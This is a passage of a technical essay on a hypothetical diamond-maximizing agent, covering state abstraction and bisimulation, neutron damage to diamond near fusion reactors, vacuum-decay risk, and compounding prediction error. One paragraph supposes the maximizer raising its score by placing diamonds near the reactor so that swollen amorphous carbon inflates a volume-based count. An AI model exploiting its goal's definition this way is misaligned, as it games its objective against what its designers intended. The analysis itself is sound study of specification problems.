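The answer is 0.5 if the tank is full half the time and 0.82 if it is full nine times in ten. So although the label can be used to score every outcome correctly, no single number is right for it.

The prediction also depends on what has happened before. Suppose the tank is equally likely to be full or empty, and a failed run leaves it as it was. Failure is nine times as likely with an empty tank, so one failure lowers the chance of a full tank from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance that the next run succeeds from 0.5 to 0.18. The label is "no diamond" before both runs, but the chance of success differs, so the coarse process is not Markov.

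Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) define the coarse probabilities in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* as weighted averages, where the weight of a detailed state is how often the agent has acted from it. An agent that counts its successes will therefore learn a figure that depends on how it has refuelled in the past. They also show that successive observations under a coarse label can depend on one another, which undermines the usual guarantees that a learned model becomes accurate. They restore a guarantee of good planning with a different statistical argument, but it covers only groups of states that behave similarly, which excludes a group containing both full and empty tanks.

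### Lumpability and bisimulation

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition a grouping must meet to avoid these problems. They studied Markov chains, which have states and probabilities but no choice of action. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem: a chain is lumpable if all the states in each group have the same probability of moving into any given group. In their example of the weather in the Land of Oz, rain and snow can share the label "bad weather" because a nice day follows either of them with probability one quarter. Full and empty tanks can't share a label, because the probability that a diamond follows is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other.

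The coarse process is Markov for any starting probabilities if the condition holds. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), if the condition fails, the process is not Markov for at least some starting probabilities. It may still be Markov for others, a property called weak lumpability. *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates* (2018) notes that the coarse probabilities can then depend on how the process started.

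Weak lumpability can hide a missing variable. Suppose that before each run a supplier fills the tank with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it empty. Every run then has a 0.82 chance of success, and past results don't help predict the next one. An agent that had only watched this routine would have no reason to think its label too coarse. But planning means comparing routines. If the agent considered a cheaper contract under which the tank was full only half the time, it would still predict 0.82, while the true chance would be 0.5.

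Few groupings are safe by luck, since most of them break the Markov property, according to *Software in the natural world* (2024).

Bisimulation extends lumpability to agents that have rewards and a choice of actions, as Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, explains. Two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ may share a group only if, for every action *a* and every group *G*,

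R(*s*₁, *a*) = R(*s*₂, *a*) and P(*G* | *s*₁, *a*) = P(*G* | *s*₂, *a*)

where R is the reward, which in the workshop doesn't depend on the action. Another name for such a grouping is a model-irrelevance abstraction. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot that washes dishes. It has to distinguish states by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but it can ignore the wallpaper. (De Blanc's maps between an old model and a new one use a looser form of bisimulation.)

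An agent can sometimes choose well with less information than it needs to predict outcomes. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman described five types of abstraction in 2006. The strictest preserves the one-step model, according to *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) summarises some weaker types, which preserve only the value of each action, or only the action that a given policy selects. If the workshop could use solar power instead, with a 0.05 chance of making a diamond, running the reactor would be the better choice whether the tank was full or empty. The agent could then ignore the fuel and still choose correctly.

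If solar power has a 0.6 chance of success, the agent should use the reactor when the tank is full and solar power when it is empty. If the tank is full half the time, an agent that checks the fuel succeeds with probability 0.75, while one that knows only the label succeeds with probability at most 0.6. A goal's own terms may therefore be enough to choose between very unequal plans, but not between closer ones.

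### Splitting states until the predictions hold

The definition of bisimulation also gives a way to repair a grouping. The agent starts with the groups its goal supplies. For each group and each action, it checks whether all members have the same probability of moving into every group. Where they differ, it splits the group and checks again, because it must now also predict moves into the new groups. It stops when no group needs splitting.

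In the workshop, the first pass separates full tanks from empty ones. On the second pass, the agent has to split the full tanks by whether the lithium lining is sound or worn. With a full tank, the next run has a 0.9 chance of success whatever the state of the lining, but a reactor with a worn lining is more likely to have an empty tank afterwards. The agent never splits states by the colour of the reactor hall, because no future amount of diamond depends on it.

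If there are finitely many states, the splitting must end, though in the worst case every state ends up in its own group. A reactor might seem to be such a case. Under deterministic laws, each exact arrangement of the fuel's particles would either lead to a successful run or not, and an exact bisimulation would have to separate the arrangements that do from those that don't. The figure of 0.9 would then be an average, as 0.82 was.

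Collisions in a hot gas quickly scramble its particles, so full tanks contain much the same mix of particle arrangements whatever the agent did earlier. The agent can therefore use an average over those arrangements. It can't do the same for the fuel level, because the proportion of full tanks depends on its own fuel orders. The argument for averaging is weaker for turbulence, where large eddies persist and the operator's choices affect them.

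### Fuel has value but no utility

After the split, the agent has a variable for fuel that its goal never mentioned. The utility function doesn't change, since a full tank and an empty one both score zero. What changes is the value function, the planner's estimate of how much future utility it can reach from a state. Write R(*s*) for the reward in a state and V(*s*) for its value. Then

V(*s*) = R(*s*) + max Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′)

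where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′ and the maximum is over the available actions *a*.

Suppose the workshop can make only one run, and having a diamond at the end is worth 1. A full tank is then worth 0.9 and an empty one 0.1, so the agent should be willing to give up up to 0.8 of a diamond for a full tank instead of an empty one. If the reactor breaks beyond repair, the fuel loses all its value to the agent, even though its utility was already zero.

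An observer who saw the agent hoarding tritium might conclude that it wanted tritium. Offering the agent a better source of power would test this. It would stop collecting tritium if it valued it only for making diamond, but would continue if its utility function rewarded tritium. Like tritium, the reactor's plasma scores zero but can have a high value while it exists.

### The causal ancestors of the reward

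Splitting states one at a time is impractical for a large model. Zhang and colleagues give a faster method for states that consist of separate variables, such as fuel, temperature and stock of diamond. They draw an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects at the next step, and an arrow to the reward from each variable that directly affects it. The reward's causal ancestors are all the variables with a path of arrows to it. They prove that grouping states by these variables alone gives a model-irrelevance abstraction.

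The proof works because the ancestors form a closed set. Anything that directly affects an ancestor is itself an ancestor, so the agent can predict the next values of the variables it has kept without using those it has dropped. The theorem requires that the agent's observations determine the underlying state, that variables affect one another only from one step to the next, and that the environments it covers differ only in variables outside the ancestral set. It shows that the ancestors are enough, but it doesn't show that the agent can always identify the smallest sufficient set, which data from a single environment may not reveal.

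Their example is CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to work out the reward at any moment. But the agent also needs both velocities to predict future rewards, since a pole that is upright now may be falling fast. Fuel plays the same role in the workshop example, where it is needed to predict later outcomes but not to evaluate the current one.

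A variable can be a good predictor without being an ancestor. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used three variables, the third of which followed the second with some noise. Their method kept the first two. A predictor that used only those two made no errors in new environments, while one that also used the third could be wrong by any amount once the experimenters set that variable to new values. Like the third variable, a fuel gauge's needle normally moves with the fuel, but an agent that relied on the needle to forecast diamonds could be badly wrong after someone bent it.

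| Variable | Scored by the goal | Needed for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel in the tank | No | Yes, because it affects the next run |
| Condition of the lithium lining | No | Yes, because it affects later fuel |
| Needle of the fuel gauge | No | Only as evidence about the fuel |
| Colour of the reactor hall | No | No |

The agent therefore scores what happens in the evaluation domain, but it has to model the causal routes into that domain, which can pass through any operating regime. The maximizer has to model neutrons because its press depends on the reactor, and the reactor's fuel supply depends on neutrons. If it had only a hand-cranked press, it wouldn't need to model them. A wider choice of machines adds to the causes the agent has to model without changing what it wants.

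*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that leaving out an ancestor can mislead an agent about how the variables it does model affect each other, if that ancestor is a common cause of them. Suppose storms both delay fuel deliveries and cut off the press's cooling water. Full tanks and successful runs will then tend to occur together, partly because both are more likely in good weather. An agent with no variable for storms would overestimate how much it could gain by buying fuel during one.

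The list of ancestors starts from the reward, so it can change when the reward does. In *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that learns to open door A and keeps only the variables for that door, so it can't use the same abstraction to open door B. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method. If an agent had stopped tracking carbon isotopes and its designer then decided that diamonds containing carbon-14 should count for less, the agent would need to learn about isotopes again.

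Wang and colleagues instead keep every variable that the robot can influence and any that affect the results of its actions. Their model includes both doors but leaves out a clock on the wall. It supports many more goals, but not one such as opening door A at one o'clock. For a designer who expects to revise the definition of diamond, the larger model may be worth using despite its size.

### How much error a grouping can allow

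Taken literally, the list of ancestors is enormous. Even a solar workshop has nuclear ancestors, because sunlight comes from fusion in the Sun. The agent can leave them out and use a measured constant instead, because the Sun's output barely changes over the life of a workshop. Approximate versions of bisimulation cover influences that vary this little.

Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the value of an action. For a given policy, let Q(*s*, *a*) be the true value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and Q̄ the value that the agent calculates from the group φ(*s*). Then

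|Q(*s*, *a*) − Q̄(φ(*s*), *a*)| ≤ (J_R + γ L J_D) / (1 − γ)

J_R is the largest error in the reward, and J_D is the largest error in predicting the next group. L measures how sharply value changes between groups. The discount factor γ, a number below one, reduces the weight of each later step. For the label "no diamond", J_R is zero, but J_D is at least 0.4 because any single prediction must miss either 0.9 or 0.1 by at least that much. The two errors are separate terms in the formula, so bringing J_R to zero does not reduce J_D.

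Another bound limits how much the agent loses by planning with groups. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that states in the same group differ by at most η in their rewards and in their chances of reaching each group. According to a result that Starre and colleagues quote, the loss in value with *n* groups is at most

[2η + 2γ(*n* − 1)η] / (1 − γ)²

With ten groups, a discount factor of 0.99 and η equal to 0.001, this comes to about 198. The maximum total reward is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing η to 0.00001 lowers the bound to about 2. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases, but a patient agent needs very accurate predictions before it can rely on the guarantee.

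If the maximizer cares equally about diamonds at all times, it does not discount the future. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discount. Its bound on the error grows with the square of the number of steps, because mistakes about the next state compound. Doubling the length of a plan therefore quadruples the bound.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) proves bounds on the long-run average reward in open-ended tasks. For the maximizer, this is the average stock of diamond. Let ε be the largest difference in value between states in the same group, both overall and for matching actions. Let K be the number of rounds of calculation needed to halve the disagreement between any two estimates of value. Under some further conditions, the agent's average reward falls short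 of the best possible by at most 16Kε. If K is 20 and ε is a thousandth of a diamond, the shortfall is at most 0.32 of a diamond, however long the agent runs.

These bounds also help an agent decide how much detail to model. Rosas splits the error in an agent's estimate of value into a learning error, from not solving the coarse problem well, and an abstraction error, from the coarseness itself. The agent should begin with a coarse description and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. In small test problems, this rule gave nearly optimal performance while discarding much of the detail. Under this rule, a maximizer that was still bad at scheduling fuel deliveries would gain little from modelling eddies in the plasma.

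Even with an accurate grouping, the agent still lacks data about unfamiliar conditions. The bound in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a separate term for errors in situations that training didn't cover. An agent could know that plasma temperature matters and still have no reliable data for temperatures above those it had tried.

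### When nobody has listed the detailed states

The theorems specify which distinctions to keep among a fixed set of detailed states, but they don't explain how an agent gets that set. For example, AIXI-atomic treats deuterium and tritium as the same substance, so splitting its categories further will never distinguish a tank of pure deuterium from a tank of the mixture that the reactor needs.

Such an agent might notice that something was missing, because past runs would help predict later ones even after it had accounted for every variable it knew. That would be evidence of a hidden difference between tanks, but it wouldn't show what the difference was. If the supplier always delivered the same mixture, there would be no evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about a variable that stays constant throughout training. Whether it belongs in the model can't be determined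 from the data, and a grouping that passed every test may fail when the variable starts to change.

Learning systems can acquire new variables, but training on the goal alone may not be enough to make them do so. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested a world model on a task that required four hidden quantities. When the model learned to predict a single value based on all four, its internal state accounted for only about 10 per cent of their variation. When it learned to predict all four, the figure was about 77 per cent. The model learned as many of the quantities as it had independent predictions to make, from one to four. Predicting a single value was enough when the quantities were visible in every observation. This suggests that a maximizer trained only to forecast its stock of diamond might never represent fuel and lining separately, unless it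 had gauges for both or had to predict them too.

In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the model gain new variables when the agent meets a new task. The agent first experiments, for instance by lifting cubes of different weights, to expose factors it can't see directly. The model then keeps the variables that determine the reward and those that directly affect them one step earlier. For the workshop, this rule would keep the fuel but could omit the lithium lining, which affects diamond only through later fuel. Zhang and colleagues instead trace the causes all the way back.

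Results can also show whether a description is adequate. Chittepu and colleagues searched for short programs that decide what an agent built on a language model should remember. In two sets of simulated tasks, the programs cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71 and 57 per cent respectively, with no detectable change in its success rate. Such tests cover only the conditions in which the agent has worked, so a workshop with a reliable fuel supplier would pass without keeping any record of fuel.

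*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) starts from the agent's complete history of actions and observations instead of a list of physical states, and proves limits on the loss from grouping histories even when the grouped process isn't Markov. No history repeats, so there are infinitely many to group, but the agent can describe them all without knowing any physics. This helps more with prediction than with scoring, because the agent would still need a way to work out from its records how much diamond there was.

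## Whether the machinery alters the matter being counted

A fusion reactor that powers diamond presses can also affect the diamonds directly. In deuterium–tritium fusion, a neutron carries away 14.1 of the 17.6 million electronvolts that each reaction releases. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the magnetic fields that confine the fuel don't stop them. Any that get through the shielding can knock carbon atoms in the diamonds out of place or turn them into other elements. This could leave less diamond, or material that the definition of diamond doesn't clearly cover.

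### A neutron in a diamond

A neutron that bounces head-on off a nucleus with *A* times its mass gives the nucleus a fraction 4*A*/(*A* + 1)² of the neutron's energy. For carbon-12 this is 48/169, or about 28 per cent, so a 14.1 MeV neutron can give a carbon nucleus 4.0 MeV. Driving an atom out of its place in the lattice takes only tens of electronvolts. *Creation of ensembles of nitrogen-vacancy centers in diamond* (2013) uses 32 eV, while *Radiation tolerance test and damage of single-crystal CVD Diamond sensor* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a value of up to 43.5 eV.

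The struck nucleus therefore has about 100,000 times the energy it needs to leave its place. It loses most of that energy to electrons, but it can still displace a few hundred other atoms.

Each displaced atom leaves a gap and often ends up sharing another atom's site. The four atoms around the gap and the two sharing a site then have three carbon neighbours each. In this simple case, one displacement removes six atoms from Arbital's count of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. All six are still carbon, and they count again if heat lets the displaced atom return to the gap.

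A fast neutron can also destroy a carbon nucleus. In one reaction, the neutron and carbon-12 become beryllium-9 and helium-4. This absorbs 5.702 MeV, according to *Characterization of Monoenergetic Neutron Reference Fields with a High Resolution Diamond Detector* (2009), but the neutron needs about 6.2 MeV because the products must also carry away its momentum. In another, the neutron breaks carbon-12 into three helium nuclei and continues on. Either reaction removes five atoms from the count, the lost carbon and its four neighbours, and heating the crystal won't bring the lost carbon back.

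These reactions are uncommon. A dose of 10²⁰ 14 MeV neutrons per square centimetre would destroy roughly three carbon atoms in 100,000. The reactions also don't make the goal ambiguous, because beryllium has four protons and helium has two, so neither counts as carbon. A slow neutron can't do either kind of damage by collision. A carbon-12 nucleus occasionally absorbs one and becomes carbon-13, which is still carbon under Arbital's definition.

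### What diamond detectors record

Researchers have measured these reactions in detail because they use diamonds to detect fusion neutrons. Each detector is a thin crystal with a metal contact on each face and a voltage across it. When a neutron strikes a nucleus, the charged fragments free electrons in the crystal, and the voltage pulls them to the contacts. The size of the resulting pulse shows how much energy the fragments deposited.

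*Upgrade of compact neutron spectrometer for high flux environments* (2017) reports the pulses from a diamond exposed to 14.1 MeV neutrons. A feature at 4 MeV comes from the hardest elastic collisions and matches the 28 per cent calculation. A broad peak at 6.5 MeV comes mainly from the break-up of carbon into three helium nuclei. Each count in a sharp peak at 8.4 MeV records the destruction of one carbon atom, in a reaction that makes beryllium and absorbs 5.7 of the 14.1 MeV.

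To isolate this reaction, Osipenko, Ripani and colleagues stacked two diamonds, each with a sensitive layer about 50 micrometres thick (*Response of diamond detector sandwich to 14 MeV neutrons*, 2015). They looked for events in which a helium nucleus made in one crystal crossed into the other, and found the peak at 8.3 MeV. The peak is now dependable enough to be used for measuring neutron flux. In *Precision cross section measurements of neutron-induced non-elastic gamma production reactions* (2026), a flux calculated from it agreed with the results of two other methods.

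Diamonds have also worked as detectors beside a large fusion machine, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England. *The single crystal diamond-based diagnostic suite of the JET tokamak* (Rigamonti, Dal Molin and colleagues, 2024) describes these detectors, which could distinguish 14 MeV neutrons from the 2.5 MeV neutrons of deuterium–deuterium fusion. A conference abstract, *Single crystal diamond detectors for nuclear spectroscopy measurements on DT plasmas* (Rigamonti, Tedoldi and colleagues), calls them reliable throughout JET's last two deuterium–tritium campaigns. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025) lists a diamond detector among the instruments planned for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France.

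One diamond at JET measured the production of tritium, which the maximizer's reactor needs for fuel. Fonnesu, Angelone and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of tritium production in the helium cooled pebble bed*, coated the diamond with lithium fluoride and put it inside a mock-up of a tritium-producing reactor lining. Its count rate followed JET's neutron monitor until the machine emitted about 10¹⁵ neutrons a second, above which the detector system saturated. A computer simulation predicted 77 per cent of the tritium production that the diamond measured.

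### How the crystals degrade

Most evidence on heavy damage comes from fission reactors, because high doses of 14 MeV neutrons are hard to obtain. Few fission neutrons have enough energy to transmute carbon, so these experiments mainly show the effects of displacement.

For comparison, *Neutron-induced transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials*, by Gilbert, Dudarev and colleagues, gives a calculated flux of 8.25 × 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimetre per second in the first wall, the layer facing the plasma, of a model fusion power plant. The last column below shows how long a diamond in that wall would take to receive each dose.

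| Neutrons per cm² | Observed effect | Time in the first wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | A 25-micrometre detector's signal changes by no more than 1 per cent | 0.2 seconds |
| 10¹⁶ | A 300-micrometre detector's signal falls to 18 per cent | 12 seconds |
| 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | Detectors of similar thickness keep about 5 per cent of their signal and turn brown-black | 7 minutes |
| 10¹⁹ | Diamond's main peak disappears from the spectrum of scattered laser light | 3.4 hours |
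| 1–2 × 10²¹ | Diamond begins to turn into graphite | 2–4 weeks |

The first two results come from earlier experiments that Osipenko and colleagues surveyed, and only the first used 14 MeV neutrons. The third comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues, and the last two come from *Probing the Nanostructure of Neutron-Irradiated Diamond Using Raman Spectroscopy* (Khomich, Khmelnitsky and Khomich, 2020). The times are rough because the first-wall flux includes slower neutrons, which do less damage, and because the wall's heat would repair some of the damage as it occurred.

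The detector signal is a poor guide to how much diamond remains. Electrons must travel through the crystal to produce a full pulse, and a few defects can trap many of them. Using data from diamonds exposed to 100 MeV protons, Zhang, Li and colleagues estimate that further damage affects the electrons less and less once there is about one defect for every 90,000 atoms. An agent measuring its diamond by the detectors' current would conclude that 95 per cent of the diamond in the third row had gone.

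Most of the diamond was still there after irradiation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging neutron radiation-induced defects in single-crystal chemical vapor deposition diamond*, examined crystals that had received the same dose at the same reactor in Dubna, Russia. Diamond's peak in scattered laser light was weaker and about twice as wide but had barely moved, and electron microscopy showed that much of the lattice remained in order. They also made the first direct images of pairs of carbon atoms sharing a lattice site.

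The number of atoms that no longer qualified for the count is less certain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues put the ratio of three-neighbour to four-neighbour carbon at about 5 per cent, rising to 16 per cent in clusters tens of nanometres across. But Khomich and colleagues judge the share of three-neighbour carbon to be negligible at any dose too low to make graphite, and some of their samples had received about 900 times as many neutrons as Zhang and Huang's.

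A rough calculation favours the lower estimate. At the Dubna dose, neutrons would hit about one atom in a million directly. Even if each of these atoms displaced several hundred others, and each displacement removed six atoms from the count, the total loss would be well below 1 per cent. The electron measurements used slices about 50 nanometres thick, cut with an ion beam, which can also damage diamond. But an undamaged diamond cut the same way showed no such signal, so the cutting doesn't obviously explain the difference. Both sides could accept the same definition of diamond, since they disagree about how many atoms meet it.

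### Disorder as a matter of degree

Heavier damage does create doubt about the definition. Above 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, Khomich and colleagues describe a mixture of damaged crystal and amorphous carbon, in which the regular pattern extends only about a nanometre, or three repeats of the lattice. Most atoms still have four carbon neighbours, so they count under Arbital's definition, which doesn't mention a crystal, although a jeweller might not call the result diamond.

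A designer who agreed with the jeweller could require the pattern to extend over some minimum distance. Physics doesn't determine whether that distance should be five nanometres or ten, so the designer would have to choose. The specification from the online discussion of language models, which excludes atoms too close to a defect, needs a similar choice about what "too close" means.

How the amount is measured also matters. The amorphous material has a density of about 2 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 3.5 for diamond, and heavily damaged diamonds can swell by up to 40 per cent. If the designer defined the goal as a volume of diamond and accepted amorphous carbon, the maximizer could raise its score by putting its diamonds next to the reactor.

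Graphite is easier to classify because none of its atoms count. The important question is whether the damaged material will become graphite or diamond when the agent heats it. According to *Observation of Shear Strain in Ion-Implanted Diamond Substrate and Diamond Nanophotonic Structures* (2025), the four-neighbour bonding survives heating if the damage stays below 2 × 10²² gaps per cubic centimetre, or about 11 per cent of the atoms. Heating produced graphite in a sample that had received a much higher dose of ions. Other estimates of the threshold are as high as 9 × 10²², or about half the atoms. The estimates differ partly because researchers usually calculate the number of gaps with software that, as Khomich and colleagues point out, ignores repair during irradiation.

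Below the threshold, heat can undo much of the damage. Khomich and colleagues heated a diamond that had lost its main peak after receiving 2 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. The peak returned at 550 °C and was close to its original position after treatment at 1,580 °C. A damaged diamond can therefore be worth more to the maximizer than its present count, if the agent has a furnace and time to use it.

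Shielding would prevent most of this. In Gilbert and colleagues' model, the neutron flux falls by a factor of about 20 between the first wall and the far side of the reactor's lining, some 60 centimetres away. Helium production in iron falls by a factor of about 400 over a similar depth, because many of the neutrons that get that far are too slow to produce it. The same should hold for carbon, whose nuclei survive collisions with neutrons below about 6 MeV.

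Distance also reduces the neutron dose. An unshielded gigawatt reactor would send about 2.8 × 10¹¹ neutrons per second through each square centimetre at 100 metres, if one ignores the air. A diamond there would receive the Dubna dose in two weeks. With a shield that stopped all but one neutron in a million, the same dose would take about 37,000 years.

### Carbon made by fusion

A maximizer short of carbon could make more from helium by the triple-alpha process, as some stars do. Two helium-4 nuclei, also called alpha particles, collide and form beryllium-8, which falls apart after about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. If a third arrives in time, the three can form carbon-12 in an excited state, 7.65 MeV above its lowest energy. The astronomer Fred Hoyle predicted this state in 1953 because stars couldn't otherwise produce enough carbon, and experimenters then found it. The excited nucleus usually breaks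 up again, but about once in 2,500 times it sheds its extra energy and becomes stable carbon.

Three helium-4 atoms weigh 3 × 4.002602 = 12.007806 atomic mass units, and a carbon-12 atom weighs exactly 12. The difference of 0.007806 units corresponds to an overall yield of 7.27 MeV, about a million times the bond energy per atom of diamond. The detectors at fusion experiments record the reverse reaction, in which a neutron supplies the same 7.27 MeV and splits carbon into three helium nuclei.

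Carbon from this process is ordinary carbon, except that it would be almost pure carbon-12 rather than the natural mixture of isotopes. A nucleus with six protons and six neutrons in its lowest energy state has no feature that depends on how it formed. Once it cools, it picks up six electrons and bonds like any other. Nearly all the carbon in natural diamonds came from helium fusion in stars before the Earth formed, so a goal that excluded carbon made in such extreme conditions would exclude every diamond ever found.

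The difficulties are practical. Carbon can capture another helium nucleus and become oxygen, so the agent would have to remove the carbon before that happened. The reaction rate depends on the cube of the density because three helium nuclei have to meet almost at once. Helium fuses in stars at temperatures similar to those in a fusion reactor, but at densities more than a trillion times that of magnetically confined fuel. A machine that released a gigawatt this way would make only about 1.5 kilograms of carbon a day.

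### Three classes of machine

The press, the deuterium–tritium reactor and the helium-burning reactor all operate within tested physics. An agent can calculate, at least roughly, what they do to nearby diamonds, and can run them to correct its mistakes. Chris Pihl, a co-founder of the American fusion company Helion, told the journalist Michael Abrams that companies build machines and collect data from them partly because plasma is very difficult to model accurately.

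Other machines might depend on untested physics but deliver ordinary products. Suppose a power station used an undiscovered reaction at 10¹⁵ eV and sent out only heat and electricity. The agent might badly misjudge how well the station worked, but because of decoupling, the diamonds in the next room would still obey the same low-energy laws.

Whether the machinery alters the matter being counted depends on what leaves the machine. If it also emitted a stable, heavy particle with the charge of an electron, one of these could attach itself to a nitrogen nucleus. Nitrogen has seven protons, but the particle would cancel the charge of one, so the atom would hold six electrons and behave chemically like carbon. As with anticarbon, whether a crystal of such atoms counted would depend on how the designer had defined carbon. Nobody has found such a particle, but the example shows that a designer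 can't assume a machine's products are ordinary just because they are cold.

The third class consists of machines that could destroy the conditions in which ordinary matter exists. The standard example is a machine that triggers vacuum decay. Empty space contains fields, including the Higgs field, whose value helps determine the masses of electrons and quarks. These fields have settled into a state that looks stable, but a state with lower energy may exist. If the Core Theory holds at energies far above those experiments have reached, the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that such a state exists.

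The change would begin in a small bubble. If σ is the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume inside it, a bubble of radius *R* has energy

*E*(*R*) = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε

The first term is the energy needed to form the wall, and the second is the energy released by the interior. A bubble smaller than *R* = 2σ/ε shrinks, because growing would take more energy than it released. A larger one expands, soon at almost the speed of light. Physicists expect a large enough bubble to arise by itself only after a time vastly longer than the age of the universe, but the concern is that a machine might make one sooner.

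Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia studied the effect of gravity on these bubbles in 1980 and concluded that chemistry as people know it would be impossible inside. The maximizer can score that outcome easily. Without carbon atoms or covalent bonds, the final stock of diamond is zero, and under the rule that sums diamond over time, the total stops growing when the bubble arrives. A milder change in the laws of physics would be harder to score. If electrons became 5 per cent heavier, something very like diamond would survive, and the designer might have to decide whether it counted.

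The probability is harder to determine than the score. Suppose that the agent expects a final stock of *S* tonnes without the machine, and that the machine would add *G* tonnes unless it triggered vacuum decay. If the chance of decay is *q*, switching it on raises the expected stock only if

(1 − *q*)(*S* + *G*) > *S*, or *q* < *G*/(*S* + *G*)

With *S* = 300 and *G* = 700, the agent could accept any risk below 70 per cent, as in the earlier choice between solar power and fusion. But vacuum decay would also destroy diamonds elsewhere. If the agent expected to have 10¹² tonnes across many star systems, the same extra 700 tonnes would justify a risk of only about 7 in 10 billion.

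The agent can't estimate such a risk by trial and error, because the first failure would leave no chance to try again. Physicists have argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, but that kind of evidence doesn't exist for a machine that creates conditions found nowhere else.

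## What wrong predictions cost when the goal is exact

An agent can define diamond perfectly, keep its stock away from stray neutrons and still end up with very little diamond because it chose a bad plan. In the formula for expected utility, all the error is then in the probabilities P, since the utility function U is exact. The error does more damage when the plan is longer or the agent compares more plans, and it does the most when the agent can't try again.

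### How errors build up over a plan

Suppose a plan has *H* steps and earns a score between 0 and 1 when it ends. The agent's model gives probabilities for the result of each step, with an error of at most ε in total variation distance, the largest gap between the model's probability for any event and the true one. If ε is 0.01 and a reactor has a 98 per cent chance of getting through a month, the model's figure must lie between 97 and 99 per cent.

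To find how far off the predicted score can be, replace the model's steps with real ones, one at a time. Let *S*₀ be the expected score if every step follows the model, and *S*ₖ the expected score if the first *k* steps follow the real world and the rest follow the model. The true expected score is then *S*_H. The only difference between *S*ₖ₋₁ and *S*ₖ is step *k*. Whatever state that step leads to, the expected score from there lies between 0 and 1, so moving a probability of at most ε from some states to others changes the total by at most ε. There are *H* replacements, so

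|*S*_H − *S*₀| ≤ *H*ε

With 50 steps and an error of 0.01 per step, the prediction can be off by 0.5. A plan with a predicted value of 0.9 might be worth 0.4.

This bound is a little too high because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the share of probability on which the model still matches the world. Each step preserves at least 1 − ε of that share, so the error in a score awarded at the end is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*H*, or about 0.395 in the example. The error reaches this limit if a reactor never fails but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance of failing for good at every step. The model's chance of completing 50 steps is then 0.605, while the true chance is 1.

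Lobel and Parr also show that the agent can lose up to twice this amount by acting on its predictions, because it may underrate the best plan and overrate the one it picks. In the example, this maximum loss is 0.79 out of a possible 1. Reducing the error per step to 0.001 lowers it to about 0.1.

When scores accumulate at every step, the possible harm from a small prediction error grows with the square of the plan's length, as in the earlier bound for tasks without a discount. The harm from a small scoring error grows only in proportion to the length, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). On a long plan, slightly wrong physics can therefore do more harm than a slightly wrong score. But a mistake in defining the goal can cause large scoring errors. For example, an agent that counts graphite instead of diamond gives the wrong score to almost everything it makes.

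The agent doesn't have to predict everything well. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a proof in which the errors that matter are those in the states the plan passes through in the real world. A maximizer that will never run its reactor above a certain pressure can be badly wrong about higher pressures without doing any worse at its goal. The paper also argues that, since nobody can tighten Lobel and Parr's bound, further progress has to come from training models differently.

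### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Overestimates and underestimates may cancel out over many plans, but the agent carries out only the plan with the highest predicted score. A plan can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated.

Suppose the agent compares 1,000 reactor designs that all have a true score of 0.5. Its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 0.82.

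| Equally good plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. The effect is weaker when some options are much better than others, because the best option can then rank first without an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their original simulation results.

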